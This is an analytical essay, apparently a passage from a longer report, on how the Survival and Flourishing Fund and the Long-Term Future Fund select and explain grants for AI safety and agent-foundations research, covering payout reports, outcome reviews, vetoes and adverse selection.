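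Even in 2024 the freedom track leaned towards speculative work. SFF gave a total of $850,000 that year to six comparable groups: ACS, Topos, Timaeus, Eisenstat, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute and Simplex, which uses ideas from physics to study what neural networks represent. The freedom track supplied 45% of that, although it directed only 17% of the round's money. The same recommenders also gave $135,000 to AGI Inherent Non-Safety, a project arguing roughly that AGI is inherently unsafe, and no other source contributed.

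The main track's funding choices changed much more, and so did its members. None of the people publicly named as main track recommenders in 2024 were named again in 2025. All of Timaeus's $343,000 in 2024 came from the main track, which gave it only $80,000 in 2025. The main track gave Eisenstat's work nothing in 2024 and $251,000 in 2025. A change of panel seems the most likely reason for such large swings in opposite directions, because neither group changed its field, so a theorist may lose a main track grant through no fault of their own.

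Some recipients appear only once. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers to the field do research in teams, got all of its $200,000 in 2025 from the freedom track. It received no grant in the 2024 round or the second round of 2023.

Orthogonal, which was trying to define in formal mathematics a goal that would be safe to give to a very capable AI, did best in 2023. Lightspeed recommended $493,000, speculators gave $275,000, and under the rules for combining the two, Orthogonal was due $713,000. SFF's own recommenders recommended nothing for it. They knew the Lightspeed amounts when they set theirs, so they may simply have thought Orthogonal had enough. Orthogonal does not appear in any later round in the table.

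Lightspeed also suited individual theorists better than SFF did, because it relied less on charities. Besides Payor's $266,000, it recommended $100,400 for one person's research on agent foundations and $32,500 for another's on agency. Neither project appears under the same name in the 2024 or 2025 tables.

Payor is the clearest case of steady support. He got $266,000 in 2023 and $210,000 in 2025, when a Speculation Grant slightly exceeded his recommendation. His programme got $207,000 in the 2026 main round, nearly all of it from Moskovitz, whereas Tallinn had paid for everything the year before.

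Softmax, the alignment company, had the opposite imbalance in 2026, with Tallinn paying most of its grant. In a round with several funders, a speculative project can depend on one funder as well as on one recommender. A new funder's money can also replace existing funding instead of adding to it. Payor's programme was not much better off after attracting a second billionaire, although it is now less vulnerable if Tallinn changes his mind.

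### What SFF leaves unpublished

The tables report funding by track, not by individual recommender, so the $1,002,000 for PIBBSS could have come entirely from one freedom recommender or in equal parts from all three. "One strong supporter" plausibly describes PIBBSS's position, but the tables don't prove it. They do show that the other nine recommenders together directed only $12,000 to it.

The table also shows only who funded a group, so it can miss recommenders who supported it. If a main track recommender admired PIBBSS but saw that the freedom track had already filled the group's budget, the table wouldn't show that support. Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts, and SFF doesn't mark the ones he changed.

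SFF doesn't list the applicants it turned down, so nobody outside the process can calculate a success rate for speculative groups. PIBBSS is absent from the 2024 table, and Median Group, a small collective of independent researchers, is absent from all three tables. Either might have been refused or might not have applied. The further funding list is the closest thing to a list of near misses. Manifund, a platform for funding small charitable projects, got nothing in 2025 but would have received $580,000 if the budget had been $5 million larger. The International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence would have received $360,000 under the same increase.

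This gap matters most for judging whether the process protects unorthodox work. If seven of 15 agent foundations applicants got money in 2025, SFF's record would be fairly ordinary, but seven of eight would make it look like a remarkably friendly funder. The published amounts would be the same in both cases.

Recommenders may fill some of the gaps themselves, since SFF allows them to publish both their initial and final curves as long as they respect the privacy of applicants and anonymous colleagues. This is awkward in a track with only three members. If Watson and Mowshowitz both published their final numbers in full, a reader could work out much of what the third member had done by subtraction. SFF tolerates that risk but asks people not to exploit it.

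Mowshowitz has come closest to explaining grants of this kind in public. His 2025 guide to nonprofits has a section on organisations that work on mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations, and readers can sort the online version by mission, funding needed and his confidence in each group. He encouraged donors who know of better causes to back them, especially "illegible or obscure" ones, and told them they didn't need his approval.

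The guide is still a poor substitute for SFF's missing reasons. Mowshowitz combined his findings from the 2024 and 2025 rounds and added groups that had applied to neither, so readers can't tell from a favourable entry whether he directed money to a group, or how much. He wrote that he could not seriously investigate every promising application, which made "substantial reliance on heuristics" inevitable. His panel gave a fifth of its money to the thirteen grants above, where rules of thumb about credentials and past results are least useful.

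Other recommenders have said less about particular groups. Shapira, who served in the main track in 2026, summed up his attitude to reducing AI risk as throwing everything at the problem. A recommender with that attitude will presumably tolerate many strange projects, but the phrase doesn't help a theorist predict which ones. In December 2026, Mowshowitz explained in *Giving Tuesday* (2026) that he had not had time to renew his guide for that year's round, and he offered a shorter update with a few top choices instead.

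## Stated reasons: what the LTFF's payout reports say about its criteria

SFF publishes the size of each grant and leaves any explanation to individual recommenders. For several years, the LTFF's managers explained their grants in signed write-ups, including their doubts, and defended their choices in the comments. These payout reports are the clearest public record of how a small funder in this field chose unusual projects, although the managers explained a smaller share of grants as the fund grew.

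### From 500 words a grant to a highlighted few

Nick Beckstead ran the fund during its first two rounds, which went mostly to established organisations and came without informative explanations, according to *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021). Habryka and his colleagues then made more grants, funded more speculative projects, and wrote far more about them.

The Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. The manager who was most excited about a grant usually wrote the case for it. These write-ups total roughly 11,500 words, including quotations from the applications, or about 500 per grant, but they vary widely in length. Shahar Avin's $40,000 grant for research on AI strategy got 40 words, while the $150,000 grant to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, got about 1,400. Habryka wrote 15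 of the 23 and averaged about 700 words, while the other three managers averaged about 125. Only one grant, $26,250 for Tessa Alexanian to run a biosecurity summit, came with no reason.

The final version of the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), on the fund's website, lists 21 grants totaling $875,150. It leaves out two projects that private donors funded instead.

The managers soon struggled to keep up the long format. In November 2019 they wrote that they had run out of time and published short explanations, which Habryka hoped to expand a few weeks later. Detailed write-ups returned in the 2021 reports, but by then the managers were showing each one to the grantee before publication. Bergal and colleagues announced that from July 2021 grantees could decline a public report altogether. After that the managers published less often and covered far more grants in each report. The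 table compares the April 2019 report with *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024).

| | April 2019 | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 21 | 327 | 141 |
| Total paid, $ million | 0.88 | 12.16 | 5.36 |
| Managers who wrote the report | 4 | 6 | 9 |
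| Grantees left out at their own request | 0 | 52 | 13 |
| Explanations | 22 of the 23 recommended grants | Some long, some short | Longer ones for "highlighted" grants |

At the 2019 average length per write-up, a report on 327 grants would have needed more than 160,000 words, too much for part-time managers to write. For a grant without a write-up, the public gets an amount and a line of description. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) describes one $25,000 grant as "exploring crucial considerations for decision-making around information hazards". Readers can learn the topic from such a line, but not why the managers chose this person or what concerns they had.

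The reasons the fund did publish also came later. The report covering a January 2022 grant came out at least 15 months after the grant. Meanwhile, the fund became more selective while outsiders had less to learn from. Excluding applications that managers dismissed at once, it accepted 50% in the period to April 2023 and 24% in the following 11 months.

Privacy explains part of the decline. The 2024 report leaves out 13 grantees and lists another 25 anonymously, and together they received about a quarter of the money. One manager suspected that some people at the start of their careers did not want a small grant to tie them publicly to effective altruism. Such applicants often have no track record, so the managers had to rely most on their own judgement in the cases readers know least about.

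### Ten grants

Mikhail Yagudin applied for $28,000 to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to about 650 contestants at two mathematics olympiads. The book is a fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, whose characters solve problems by forming hypotheses and testing them. Habryka argued that it teaches scientific thinking unusually well and that a substantial number of the best people in his community, including some of the fund's managers, had found the community through the book. He also thought olympiad contestants were good recipients because they are very able and have not yet made big decisions about their lives. He considered the team the weakest part of the case, since he did not know Yagudin and had heard no strong endorsement of him, but he was reassured by the limited downside and by Yagudin's partners, who had run similar projects.

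Alex Turner, a doctoral student in computer science, received $30,000 to work on a way of measuring how much an AI agent changes its surroundings, so that designers could limit the change. Habryka thought this line of work very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of alignment, and several researchers he had spoken to agreed. He recommended the grant anyway, partly because Turner had worked through many mathematics textbooks, reviewed them in public, asked for criticism early and quickly produced new results. Other researchers he trusted were excited by those results, and without their support he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one as large. He asked readers not to take the grant as an endorsement of the research direction.

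Habryka expressed hesitation about two smaller grants. Connor Flexman got $20,000 for independent research with John Salvatier, who was studying how experts pass on their skills. Habryka disclosed that he lived in the same group house as Flexman, was the grant's main backer, and had seen no hard evidence of Flexman's judgement that an outsider could check. In the grant's favour, he cited his own impression of Flexman's potential and a strong recommendation from Salvatier. Habryka had the least confidence in the grant to Orpheus Lummis, who got $10,000 to study AI safety before starting a doctorate. He didn't know Lummis well and had not had time to follow up the positive reviews he had received. But the fund had already paid for an event that Lummis ran successfully, and the grant was the smallest of the round.

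AI Safety Camp got $25,000 for its third camp for new researchers, near Madrid. Past participants had given Habryka broadly positive feedback, and he saw few other opportunities for people in Europe. But he wasn't sure he had observed any significant results from the two earlier camps, and participants' reviews suggested that personal conflicts had spoiled the experience for many. He also worried that the camp might become the centre of alignment work in Europe without being good enough for that role.

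Alex Zhu wrote up three grants of $30,000 each for "deconfusion" research, which tries to make vague ideas about AI safety precise. All three grantees used methods from other fields or from pure mathematics. Nikhil Kunapuli looked to biology, where most mutations destroy neither the organism nor its ecosystem, and hoped this would help explain how an AI system could try new behaviour safely. David Girardo drew on category theory, differential geometry and neuroscience to study how minds represent abstractions. Anand Srinivasan wanted to prove what a particular AI system can and cannot represent; AlphaGo, for example, can represent only things about Go.

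Zhu gave almost the same reasons each time: he found the research promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to the person. He also disclosed that Srinivasan had been chief technology officer of a company the two had founded together. He expressed no doubts in any of the three write-ups. Zhu promised that researchers at MIRI would assess the work, but no assessment seems to have been made public. He left the fund early in 2020. According to *Long Term Future Fund September 2020 grants* (2020), the remaining managers then looked for new colleagues with strong backgrounds in AI safety and strategy.

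Habryka wrote his longest defence of a heterodox agenda for a $50,000 grant to MIRI. He compared MIRI's aim to the work of Turing and Shannon, who created basic theories that made whole fields intelligible. As evidence of progress, he cited an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. He also admired the staff for having worked on alignment when it brought neither money nor status. He was unsure how large the grant should be, and wrote that he was confused. MIRI already had enough money, which argued for a small sum, but he also thought a few organisations probably achieve far more than the rest and remain good uses of money long after their immediate needs are met. In the S-process, a recommender with this uncertainty would have to decide how steeply to draw MIRI's curve.

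By May 2021 the fund had a different committee. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report includes $35,000 for John Wentworth to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds arrive at the same concepts. In their summary, the managers relied on what he had already written, which they described as a huge amount of high-quality work that had influenced leading safety researchers. Wentworth was unaffiliated and his subject was unusual, but anyone could read the work they cited.

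### What the reasons have in common

The next table shows which considerations count in favour of seven of the April 2019 grants. Kunapuli's grant represents Zhu's three. The last column covers praise from people the manager consulted or trusted.

| Grant | Judgement of the person | Earlier work | Low cost or risk | No other funder | Personal acquaintance | Argued route to impact | Praise from others |
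|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagudin | – | – | yes | – | – | yes | – |
| Turner | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Flexman | yes | – | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Lummis | – | yes | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
| AI Safety Camp | yes | yes | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
| Kunapuli | yes | – | – | – | yes | – | – |
| MIRI | yes | yes | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

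Some entries are debatable. Flexman has no mark for earlier work because Habryka mentions his projects but says he has not seen verifiable results. Kunapuli has no mark for a route to impact because Zhu describes the idea without arguing that it would have an impact.

The managers clearly used more than one test. The olympiad grant rested on an argument about impact, with almost no information about the applicant, whereas the case for Kunapuli's grant was almost entirely about the applicant. Strength in one respect could make up for weakness in another. Other people's good opinion played a part in at least nine of the full set of 23 write-ups.

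The managers do not cite the lack of another funder as a reason for any of these seven grants. They do for a few others, such as the grant to CFAR, which had skipped its usual fundraiser and might have had to lay off staff. They may have assumed that individuals lacked other funding, since individuals had few places to apply in 2019. But this is a guess, and Turner already had a teaching assistantship that paid for his doctorate.

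Personal acquaintance mattered more than one would guess from the three marks. Habryka wrote in the comments that he had never interacted directly with about six of the people whose grants he wrote up, but that a manager usually had a second-degree connection to an applicant. A common reason for rejection was that the plan looked good but he couldn't assess the applicant without spending a lot of time. He estimated that evaluating a stranger took an extra five hours, often ten, and expected that grants made without this work would do harm on average. Acquaintance therefore helped by reducing the time needed to evaluate an application, though the managers did not treat it as a merit.

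Managers and their advisers could assess Turner and Wentworth without a personal introduction, because both had published a lot of work on the forum that Habryka ran. Habryka listed good judgement in such public discussions as a substitute for knowing someone. This favoured theorists who write clearly and often over those who think well but publish little.

A good opinion of the applicant did not always lead to a grant. Jeffrey Ladish asked for money to spend five months studying whether anyone could usefully prepare for rebuilding civilisation after a collapse. Habryka published his feedback in the thread, with excerpts from the application. He thought better of Ladish after talking to him and considered him a decent candidate for such research, but still thought the subject was too low a priority. In Turner's case, Habryka had doubted the research but deferred to others who believed in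 it, whereas Ladish apparently had no such supporters.

These explanations come from the managers who were most enthusiastic about each grant, so they leave out much of what the other managers thought. The fund does seem to have been open about conflicts of interest. In an EA Forum exchange, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a manager said that the write-up described a possible conflict if that person's vote had affected the decision, and that sometimes a less involved manager added a second assessment. Habryka, for example, disclosed that he was technically a CFAR employee because of CFAR's support for LessWrong.

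The round also tested, on a small scale, whether it mattered if a grant had one enthusiast or general agreement. The managers first scored the grants together, but some felt that this favoured projects everyone found vaguely good and nobody found exciting. They then let each manager assign 15% of the budget mostly at their own discretion, subject to a veto, and distributed the rest using a larger allocation from everyone. With so few managers, who had already spent weeks persuading one another, the new method only added one grant and removed another.

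### The argument of 2019

The report drew more than 240 comments, many from grateful readers. One reader found it more transparent than a typical report by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Another calculated that 20 of the 23 grants, totaling 73% of the money, went to projects that individual donors and large foundations would probably have missed. Critics objected mainly to the novels, grants for friends of the community, and the influence of social connections.

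The most careful critic of the olympiad grant argued that it failed effective altruism's own standard of evidence. If the aim was to interest contestants in doing good, the critic said, there were much cheaper books on the subject and a free recorded lecture by the philosopher Peter Singer, and if the aim was to teach reasoning, the contestants needed it least. The price of about $43 per person also puzzled readers. Each set had four hardback volumes and about 2,000 pages.

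Habryka replied that the olympiad organisers had read the novel and wanted it as a prize, and that they would not have wanted a book that looked like recruitment. He thought it would be wrong to press teenagers to join a movement and cared more about helping them think. He also rejected the critic's standard, arguing that managers should fund whatever they believe will do the most good, even when they can't easily convey their reasons, and then work hard to explain as much as they can. Yagudin added that he had promised the organisers nothing and had only asked whether they would like the books if he found a sponsor.

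Habryka's case for the organisers' choice is convincing, but his evidence for the book's effects was weak. He mostly saw the people it had brought into his community, and could not see those who gave up after a chapter or came away with a lower opinion of the subject. Several commenters proposed printing only the opening chapters, which would have been a cheaper trial. He replied, again from his own experience, that he had had less success giving away such booklets than lending out full copies.

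Other critics saw some of the personal grants as sinecures for insiders in the San Francisco Bay Area. They singled out $20,000 for Lauren Lee, a former CFAR instructor who wanted a year to recover from burnout and test new projects. One of the more polite critics thought that two years in the field should have produced more concrete evidence. Habryka had already conceded much of this in his write-up. He didn't know her well enough to judge her work, relied on people he trusted, and would probably not renew the grant without an exciting new project. He argued that low salaries had left people like Lee without savings, and that a year's security might help them find a better role.

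Readers also disliked the idea that knowing a manager helped. One wanted the fund to judge proposals anonymously if managers lacked time to investigate people, and another suggested spending 5% of the fund on a secretariat. Habryka agreed that the fund should consider hiring someone part-time. But he thought few people had both good judgement in this area and no other full-time job, so requiring more hours would make decisions worse.

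He similarly justified the $10,000 minimum on grants at the time by CEA's administrative cost, which he put at very roughly $2,000 per grant. A commenter answered that a $5,000 grant might easily do enough good to justify that cost, and that the minimum encouraged people to ask for too much. The commenter was right, at least if the managers trusted their own claim that good projects differ hugely in value, because a fixed minimum shut out small grants whatever their merits. By 2023 the managers' published examples of possible grants included one for $2,000.

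The rudest comment listed the grants in a few scornful words each. Habryka replied that how weird a project feels is a poor guide to its impact in either direction, but that he was confident it predicted better than anything else whether the project could get money from a major funder in effective altruism. He blamed the funders less than the social pressure they were under. Another commenter defended the instinct to distrust weird projects, saying it protects people from cults and con men even when they can't say what is wrong.

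One early commenter warned that managers would stop writing detailed explanations if every one brought an attack. That is partly what happened, although growth and lack of time explain more of it, and Habryka said he was happy with how readers had received the report. Still, the grants that managers explained most frankly drew many of the attacks. Ought, a non-profit that applied alignment ideas to practical tools, got $50,000 with a short paragraph of explanation, and drew far less argument than the novels.

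### How the bets turned out

In 2021 Sempere looked up the results of grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, after they had at least two years to produce something. Ozzie Gooen, who had received $70,000 from the fund in April 2019, suggested the project. Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and rated the result against what one might have expected. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of perceived conflicts of interest.

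| Sempere's rating | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which disappointed him at first, though he then thought it might be about right for a funder that takes risks. If all six of the obscure grants had succeeded, the rate would be 74%. Those six averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the others, so the outcomes are most uncertain for some of the largest grants.

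The ratings are relative to expectations, so a project can do "as well as expected" and achieve very little if nobody expected much. Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow that got $50,000, received this rating because the grant had kept it open until 2020 and it was still running events online. Sempere thought the case for its impact was much the same as it had been three years earlier. A hits-based funder needs to know whether one or two grants did enormous good, and a count of projects that met expectations can't show that.

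Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment, did better than expected after his $39,000 grant. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. The hostile commenter had called his videos unsuccessful in 2019. Sempere wrote that even in this case the result depends on whether the viewers went on to become researchers or donors, which is hard to find out.

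He published only these two ratings in full, because he didn't want to judge private people publicly when he might be wrong, and showed the rest to some of the managers. Outsiders therefore can't tell how he rated Turner, Flexman or Zhu's three grantees. He also found that some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing had work that was unpublished or hard to find. A web search favors people who write online, who were also the people the managers found easiest to assess. Commenters pointed out that the fund of 2021 was quite different from the one he had studied.

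Sempere's most useful finding is that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better. This supports judging applicants by their earlier work rather than by a manager's impression of their potential, though Sempere noted that people must then work for free first. Requiring earlier work would also have excluded much of what made the fund's early grants unusual.

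In 2025, SFF recommended grants for Wentworth's research, AI Safety Camp and MIRI, so other evaluators still saw promise in them years after the LTFF funded them, though SFF's recommenders come from the same small field and may share the LTFF managers' tastes. Alexanian's summit was the only one of these grants for which the LTFF gave no reason, but its outcome is among the better documented, because the organisers wrote a public retrospective in 2021.

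The LTFF's managers had not planned a systematic follow-up. In 2019 Habryka said that the fund lacked the time and that he would look closely at past results when grantees applied again. That approach misses grantees who never reapply, likely including some whose projects failed. In 2023 a manager announced that the fund was preparing retrospective evaluations, particularly of grants that paid people to learn new skills, which internal checks had suggested were often useful. The fund hoped to involve outside groups to reduce bias. When the manager said the fund had made these skills grants for only a year or two, a reader pointed to the $10,000 grant to Lummis in 2019. The evaluations don't seem to have been published.

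SFF doesn't appear to have published a comparable review of its past grants. Anyone could repeat Sempere's search with the names in SFF's tables, and organisations leave more traces online than individuals do. But an evaluator couldn't rate the results against SFF's expectations from the tables alone, because they give the amount of each grant but not what SFF expected from it.

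## Grounds for refusal: harm, adverse selection and legal risk

The LTFF's payout reports explain why managers approved grants, but the managers published much less about refusals, and SFF publishes no reasons for its refusals. But a fund that follows its most enthusiastic evaluator needs good grounds for refusal more than a fund that waits for agreement, because one person's enthusiasm can get a project funded that everyone else would sensibly avoid. The project might do harm, other funders might know something damaging about the applicant, or the payment might cause legal trouble for the charity that makes it.

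### Harm and the most optimistic evaluator

When a grant merely fails, the fund loses the money and the good it could have done elsewhere. Some projects can do more damage, as when a clumsy advocate turns people against the cause or a researcher publishes a method that mainly helps others build dangerous systems.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why well-meaning people approve such projects too often. In its model, any member of a group can carry out a plan alone. Everyone is unbiased and wants the common good, but each person's estimate of the plan's value is a little too high or too low. The plan goes ahead if even one estimate is above zero, so the most optimistic member decides for everybody. The resulting excess of bad initiatives is called the unilateralist's curse.

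In their model, errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the chance that a moderately harmful project, with a true value of −1, goes ahead for panels of different sizes.

| Evaluators | One enthusiast is enough | The average estimate decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 4% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.7% |
| 12 | 87% | 0.03% |

The middle column overstates the danger for SFF, whose early panels had about six recommenders and whose 2025 panel had twelve. Its figures are high for panels that size, but SFF's recommenders read each other's notes and argue, which brings their estimates closer together, and the funder can cut a grant at the end. A recommender with a limited budget also has to think a project is better than the alternatives, not just better than nothing. If each of the twelve backs only projects they estimate at 1 or more, the chance that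 someone backs the harmful project falls from 87% to 24%.

Bostrom and colleagues similarly advise each person to estimate what a plan is worth assuming everyone else has looked at it and declined. In one version of their model, for a group of four, the best threshold for acting is one standard deviation above zero. They also suggest sharing information or accepting a majority vote.

Averaging does so well in the table because the model assumes that people's errors are independent. An unorthodox theorist would dispute that assumption. If most alignment researchers learned the same arguments against an agenda from the same few people, adding more of them to the panel repeats any error they share.

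The paper also considers a related objection, that much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted them down. Its example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought that doing so was wrong. The philosophers reply that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures, and that the curse may have done some good by offsetting too much deference to authority. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that unilateral action has mostly been beneficial.

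The point about deference is the most useful part of this exchange for alignment funding. Habryka thought in 2019 that a project's weirdness was the best predictor of whether a major funder would refuse it. If he was right, the field is already biased against unusual work, and a few funders who follow champions help correct that bias. This is a good defence of grants whose worst result is a wasted salary, but a poor defence of a project that several informed people think is dangerous, because their reluctance may be the only thing preventing the damage.

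### From vetoes to asterisks

Giving every evaluator a veto can protect against harmful grants, but it also lets the most pessimistic evaluator block good ones, as Bostrom and colleagues point out. In the model, if six evaluators can each block a project with a true value of +1, at least one of them will wrongly block it 65% of the time.

In the first S-process round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), in late 2019, each of the six recommenders could veto the group's official endorsement of a grant. A veto removed it from the published list, but the funders could still make the grant. SFF promised to show its own grants on its homepage in any case but made no such promise for Tallinn's, so a grant that one recommender vetoed and Tallinn funded could have left no public trace.

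The recommenders soon had doubts about the arrangement and voted unanimously to drop it, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). The veto returned in the *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) and remained in the *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). SFF gave no reason for either change. In the second half of 2021, SFF listed its grants with neither a veto nor any mark of dissent.

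In the first half of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) began using asterisks to mark grants that a recommender wished to disendorse publicly, one for each objector. The table shows the objections that became public in three rounds.

| Round | Disendorsed grants | Grants without an asterisk |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | Earth Law Center, $100,000 | ACS, $425,000; Topos Institute, $397,000; Median Group, $250,000 |
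| Second half of 2022 | None | Topos Institute, $653,000; Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs, $170,000 |
| 2025 | Ovelle Bio, $108,000; Zig Zag Technology, $30,000 | All thirteen conceptual grants, including PIBBSS and ACS |

The objectors opposed an environmental law group and two companies. Nobody publicly objected to Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs, listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022), although its name suggests proofs that many alignment researchers would not welcome. The recommenders either thought this kind of theory was harmless or did not think a dull grant was worth opposing publicly.

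The Earth Law Center's case also shows how much decisions depend on who the recommenders are. It received $30,000 in the 2019 round, when any of the six recommenders could have struck it from the list. In 2022, one of five recommenders disendorsed a grant more than three times as large. SFF doesn't publish the reason, so an outsider can't tell whether the objector expected harm or only waste.

An asterisk doesn't reduce a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant, and the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which the fund was using by 2024, can't block one. A recommender who believes a grant is dangerous has to persuade either its champion or Tallinn. Objectors had more control at the Long-Term Future Fund, where a strongly negative score could block a grant. The Lightcone Commons has no veto.

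### What other funders already know

A lenient funder tends to receive the projects that better-informed funders have refused, a problem known as adverse selection. Evaluators who judge a project only by its application may miss that someone else has already investigated it. Zhang (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, warned new grantmakers and wealthy donors that if a fairly well-known project had no money from the LTFF or its peers, there was a decent chance that one of them had looked at it and said no.

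He described refusals he had seen, mostly at the LTFF, after changing details and merging some cases to protect the applicants. Many of the projects later got money from someone else. Several would be hard to recognise from the application alone:

- An academic proposed a new line of research on existential safety. A respected scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that it was a common line of inquiry there.
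- An applicant wanted to re-evaluate AI safety from a neglected academic perspective. An acquaintance in the general field said that the applicant's published work lacked rigour by the field's usual standards.
- An application had plenty of buzzwords and some endorsements, but the managers could not see how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable.
- A good application came from someone who had already received a research grant and had produced no results, not even negative ones, and no explanation.
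- Another grantmaker reported serious doubts about a project leader's professional competence in a sensitive field.
- A colleague had heard rumours about an applicant. Zhang investigated and found enough problems of character or integrity to refuse. He gave plagiarism, faked data and broken contracts as examples of what such problems can involve.

Disappointing results from an earlier grant were perhaps the most common reason on his list. In most refusals overall, though, the managers simply did not think the likely results justified the cost.

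Zhang gave several reasons for keeping such information private. The managers had often learned it in confidence, and writing it up took time and could look like an attack on someone weaker. Fewer people would apply if a refusal might become public. Other funders might also treat one committee's subjective opinion as fact. But many funders didn't ask, and some guessed wrong. Several donors told one LTFF manager that they had funded a project because they were sure the LTFF would fund it, and they could do it faster. In some of these cases, the LTFF had already refused.

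His list also includes a case that supports the lenient funder. He had started to investigate minor worries about an applicant's history when he learned that another grantmaker had already funded the applicant, apparently without doing the same checks. He followed up later and was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true. He presented the case as an example of being too cautious.

### How much a refusal should count

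A refusal by another funder is evidence against a project, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the funder refuses sound projects. Suppose 20 of every 100 applicants have a serious hidden fault. The first funder finds the fault in ten of them and refuses those ten. It also refuses a fixed share of the other 90 because of cost or taste.

| Share of the other 90 refused | Sound projects refused | Faulty projects refused | Faulty share of all refusals |
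|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 12 | 43% |
| 60% | 48 | 16 | 25% |
| 90% | 72 | 19 | 21% |

A second funder who sees only the refused projects should be very suspicious of those in the first row and hardly more suspicious than usual of those in the last. So an LTFF refusal was weaker evidence against a project after the FTX collapse, when the fund was turning away work it would once have supported, than in 2021.

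The last row also roughly describes an unorthodox theorist's position. If most funders refuse nearly everyone with a certain agenda, their refusal of one more such person is almost no evidence about that person's honesty or competence. It does show that the funders doubt the agenda, but they usually state their doubts openly, and a recommender can read the arguments and disagree.

How much checking a funder should do also depends on how bad the worst projects are. Someone from Manifund replied to Zhang that funding work on the long-term future is like investing in early-stage startups, where missing the one great success is worse than funding 99 failures. A second commenter objected that investors can lose only the money they put in, while a grant can do harm by funding combative outreach or someone with poor judgement about dangerous information.

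The first commenter then gave an example in which one of 100 projects is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each, and the rest are worth nothing. Funding everything yields +600. A screening process that stops all the harmful projects but also turns away great ones half the time yields +500 on average. If instead two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, funding everything loses 1,000, while the same screening gains 1,000 on average. The commenter's intuition was that the best projects are much better than the worst are bad, which is more plausible for mathematics than for outreach to politicians.

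### Could a three-month recommender find out?

Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, calls adverse selection extremely important and offers a simple remedy, asking the grantmakers or experts who might know more. He admits that this doesn't always work, because some of what they know is secret and some would take too long to explain. *SFF is very suboptimal*, almost certainly also by him, suggests that SFF may not be set up to deal with adverse selection, since recommenders don't normally see what professional grantmakers know about an organisation.

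A recommender who serves for about three months could have caught some of Zhang's cases more easily than others. One well-chosen phone call would have been enough to catch the unoriginal academic and the weak publication record. Catching the disguised capabilities research required careful reading, which is hard with 200 applications to review in 30 hours, though a colleague who knows machine learning might have noticed it.

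An applicant who had produced nothing is harder to identify. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says it generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant. Grantees report to whichever entity paid them, if they report at all. Some people at SFF may remember a group, but a new recommender has no routine record to consult. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund could look up their own earlier grants.

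Rumours and confidential warnings are the hardest information for a panel to get. People pass them to someone they trust to be discreet, and they may not trust a panel that is temporary and perhaps anonymous. In the early years Habryka partly solved this problem for SFF by working for both funds. He was a named recommender in all five rounds from late 2019 to the end of 2021, and an LTFF manager for much of that time. Even so, he could hardly have told the rest of the panel what LTFF had heard in confidence.

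SFF gives no feedback to applicants it refuses, so a group that fails in one round can truthfully tell the next funder that it doesn't know why.

### Rivals, colleagues and grifters

Habryka told the critic behind *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* that he believes the S-process protects funders from grifters and confidence games. The critic didn't see how, since recommenders compete for the funder's approval. Habryka answered that recommenders also criticise each other.

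The two were partly discussing different people, since a grifter may be an applicant who deceives evaluators or an evaluator who flatters the funder. Rivalry among recommenders works best against the flattering evaluator, because the other recommenders can read that evaluator's reasoning.

SFF's process protects less against a deceitful applicant than it appears to, because of how its algorithm allocates money. Suppose recommender B spends ten hours proving that recommender C's favourite group has faked its results. C's simulated budget goes to C's second choice, and none of it comes to B unless the funder also loses confidence in C. B has helped everyone but has ten fewer hours for B's own candidates. At a foundation, an officer who catches a fraud before the grant goes out spares the whole staff embarrassment, so the staff have more reason to prevent a mistake, though also more reason to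 hide one afterwards.

Competition among panelists also can't reveal facts that none of them knows. For example, twelve panelists who have all read the same AI summary will not discover that an applicant broke a contract elsewhere.

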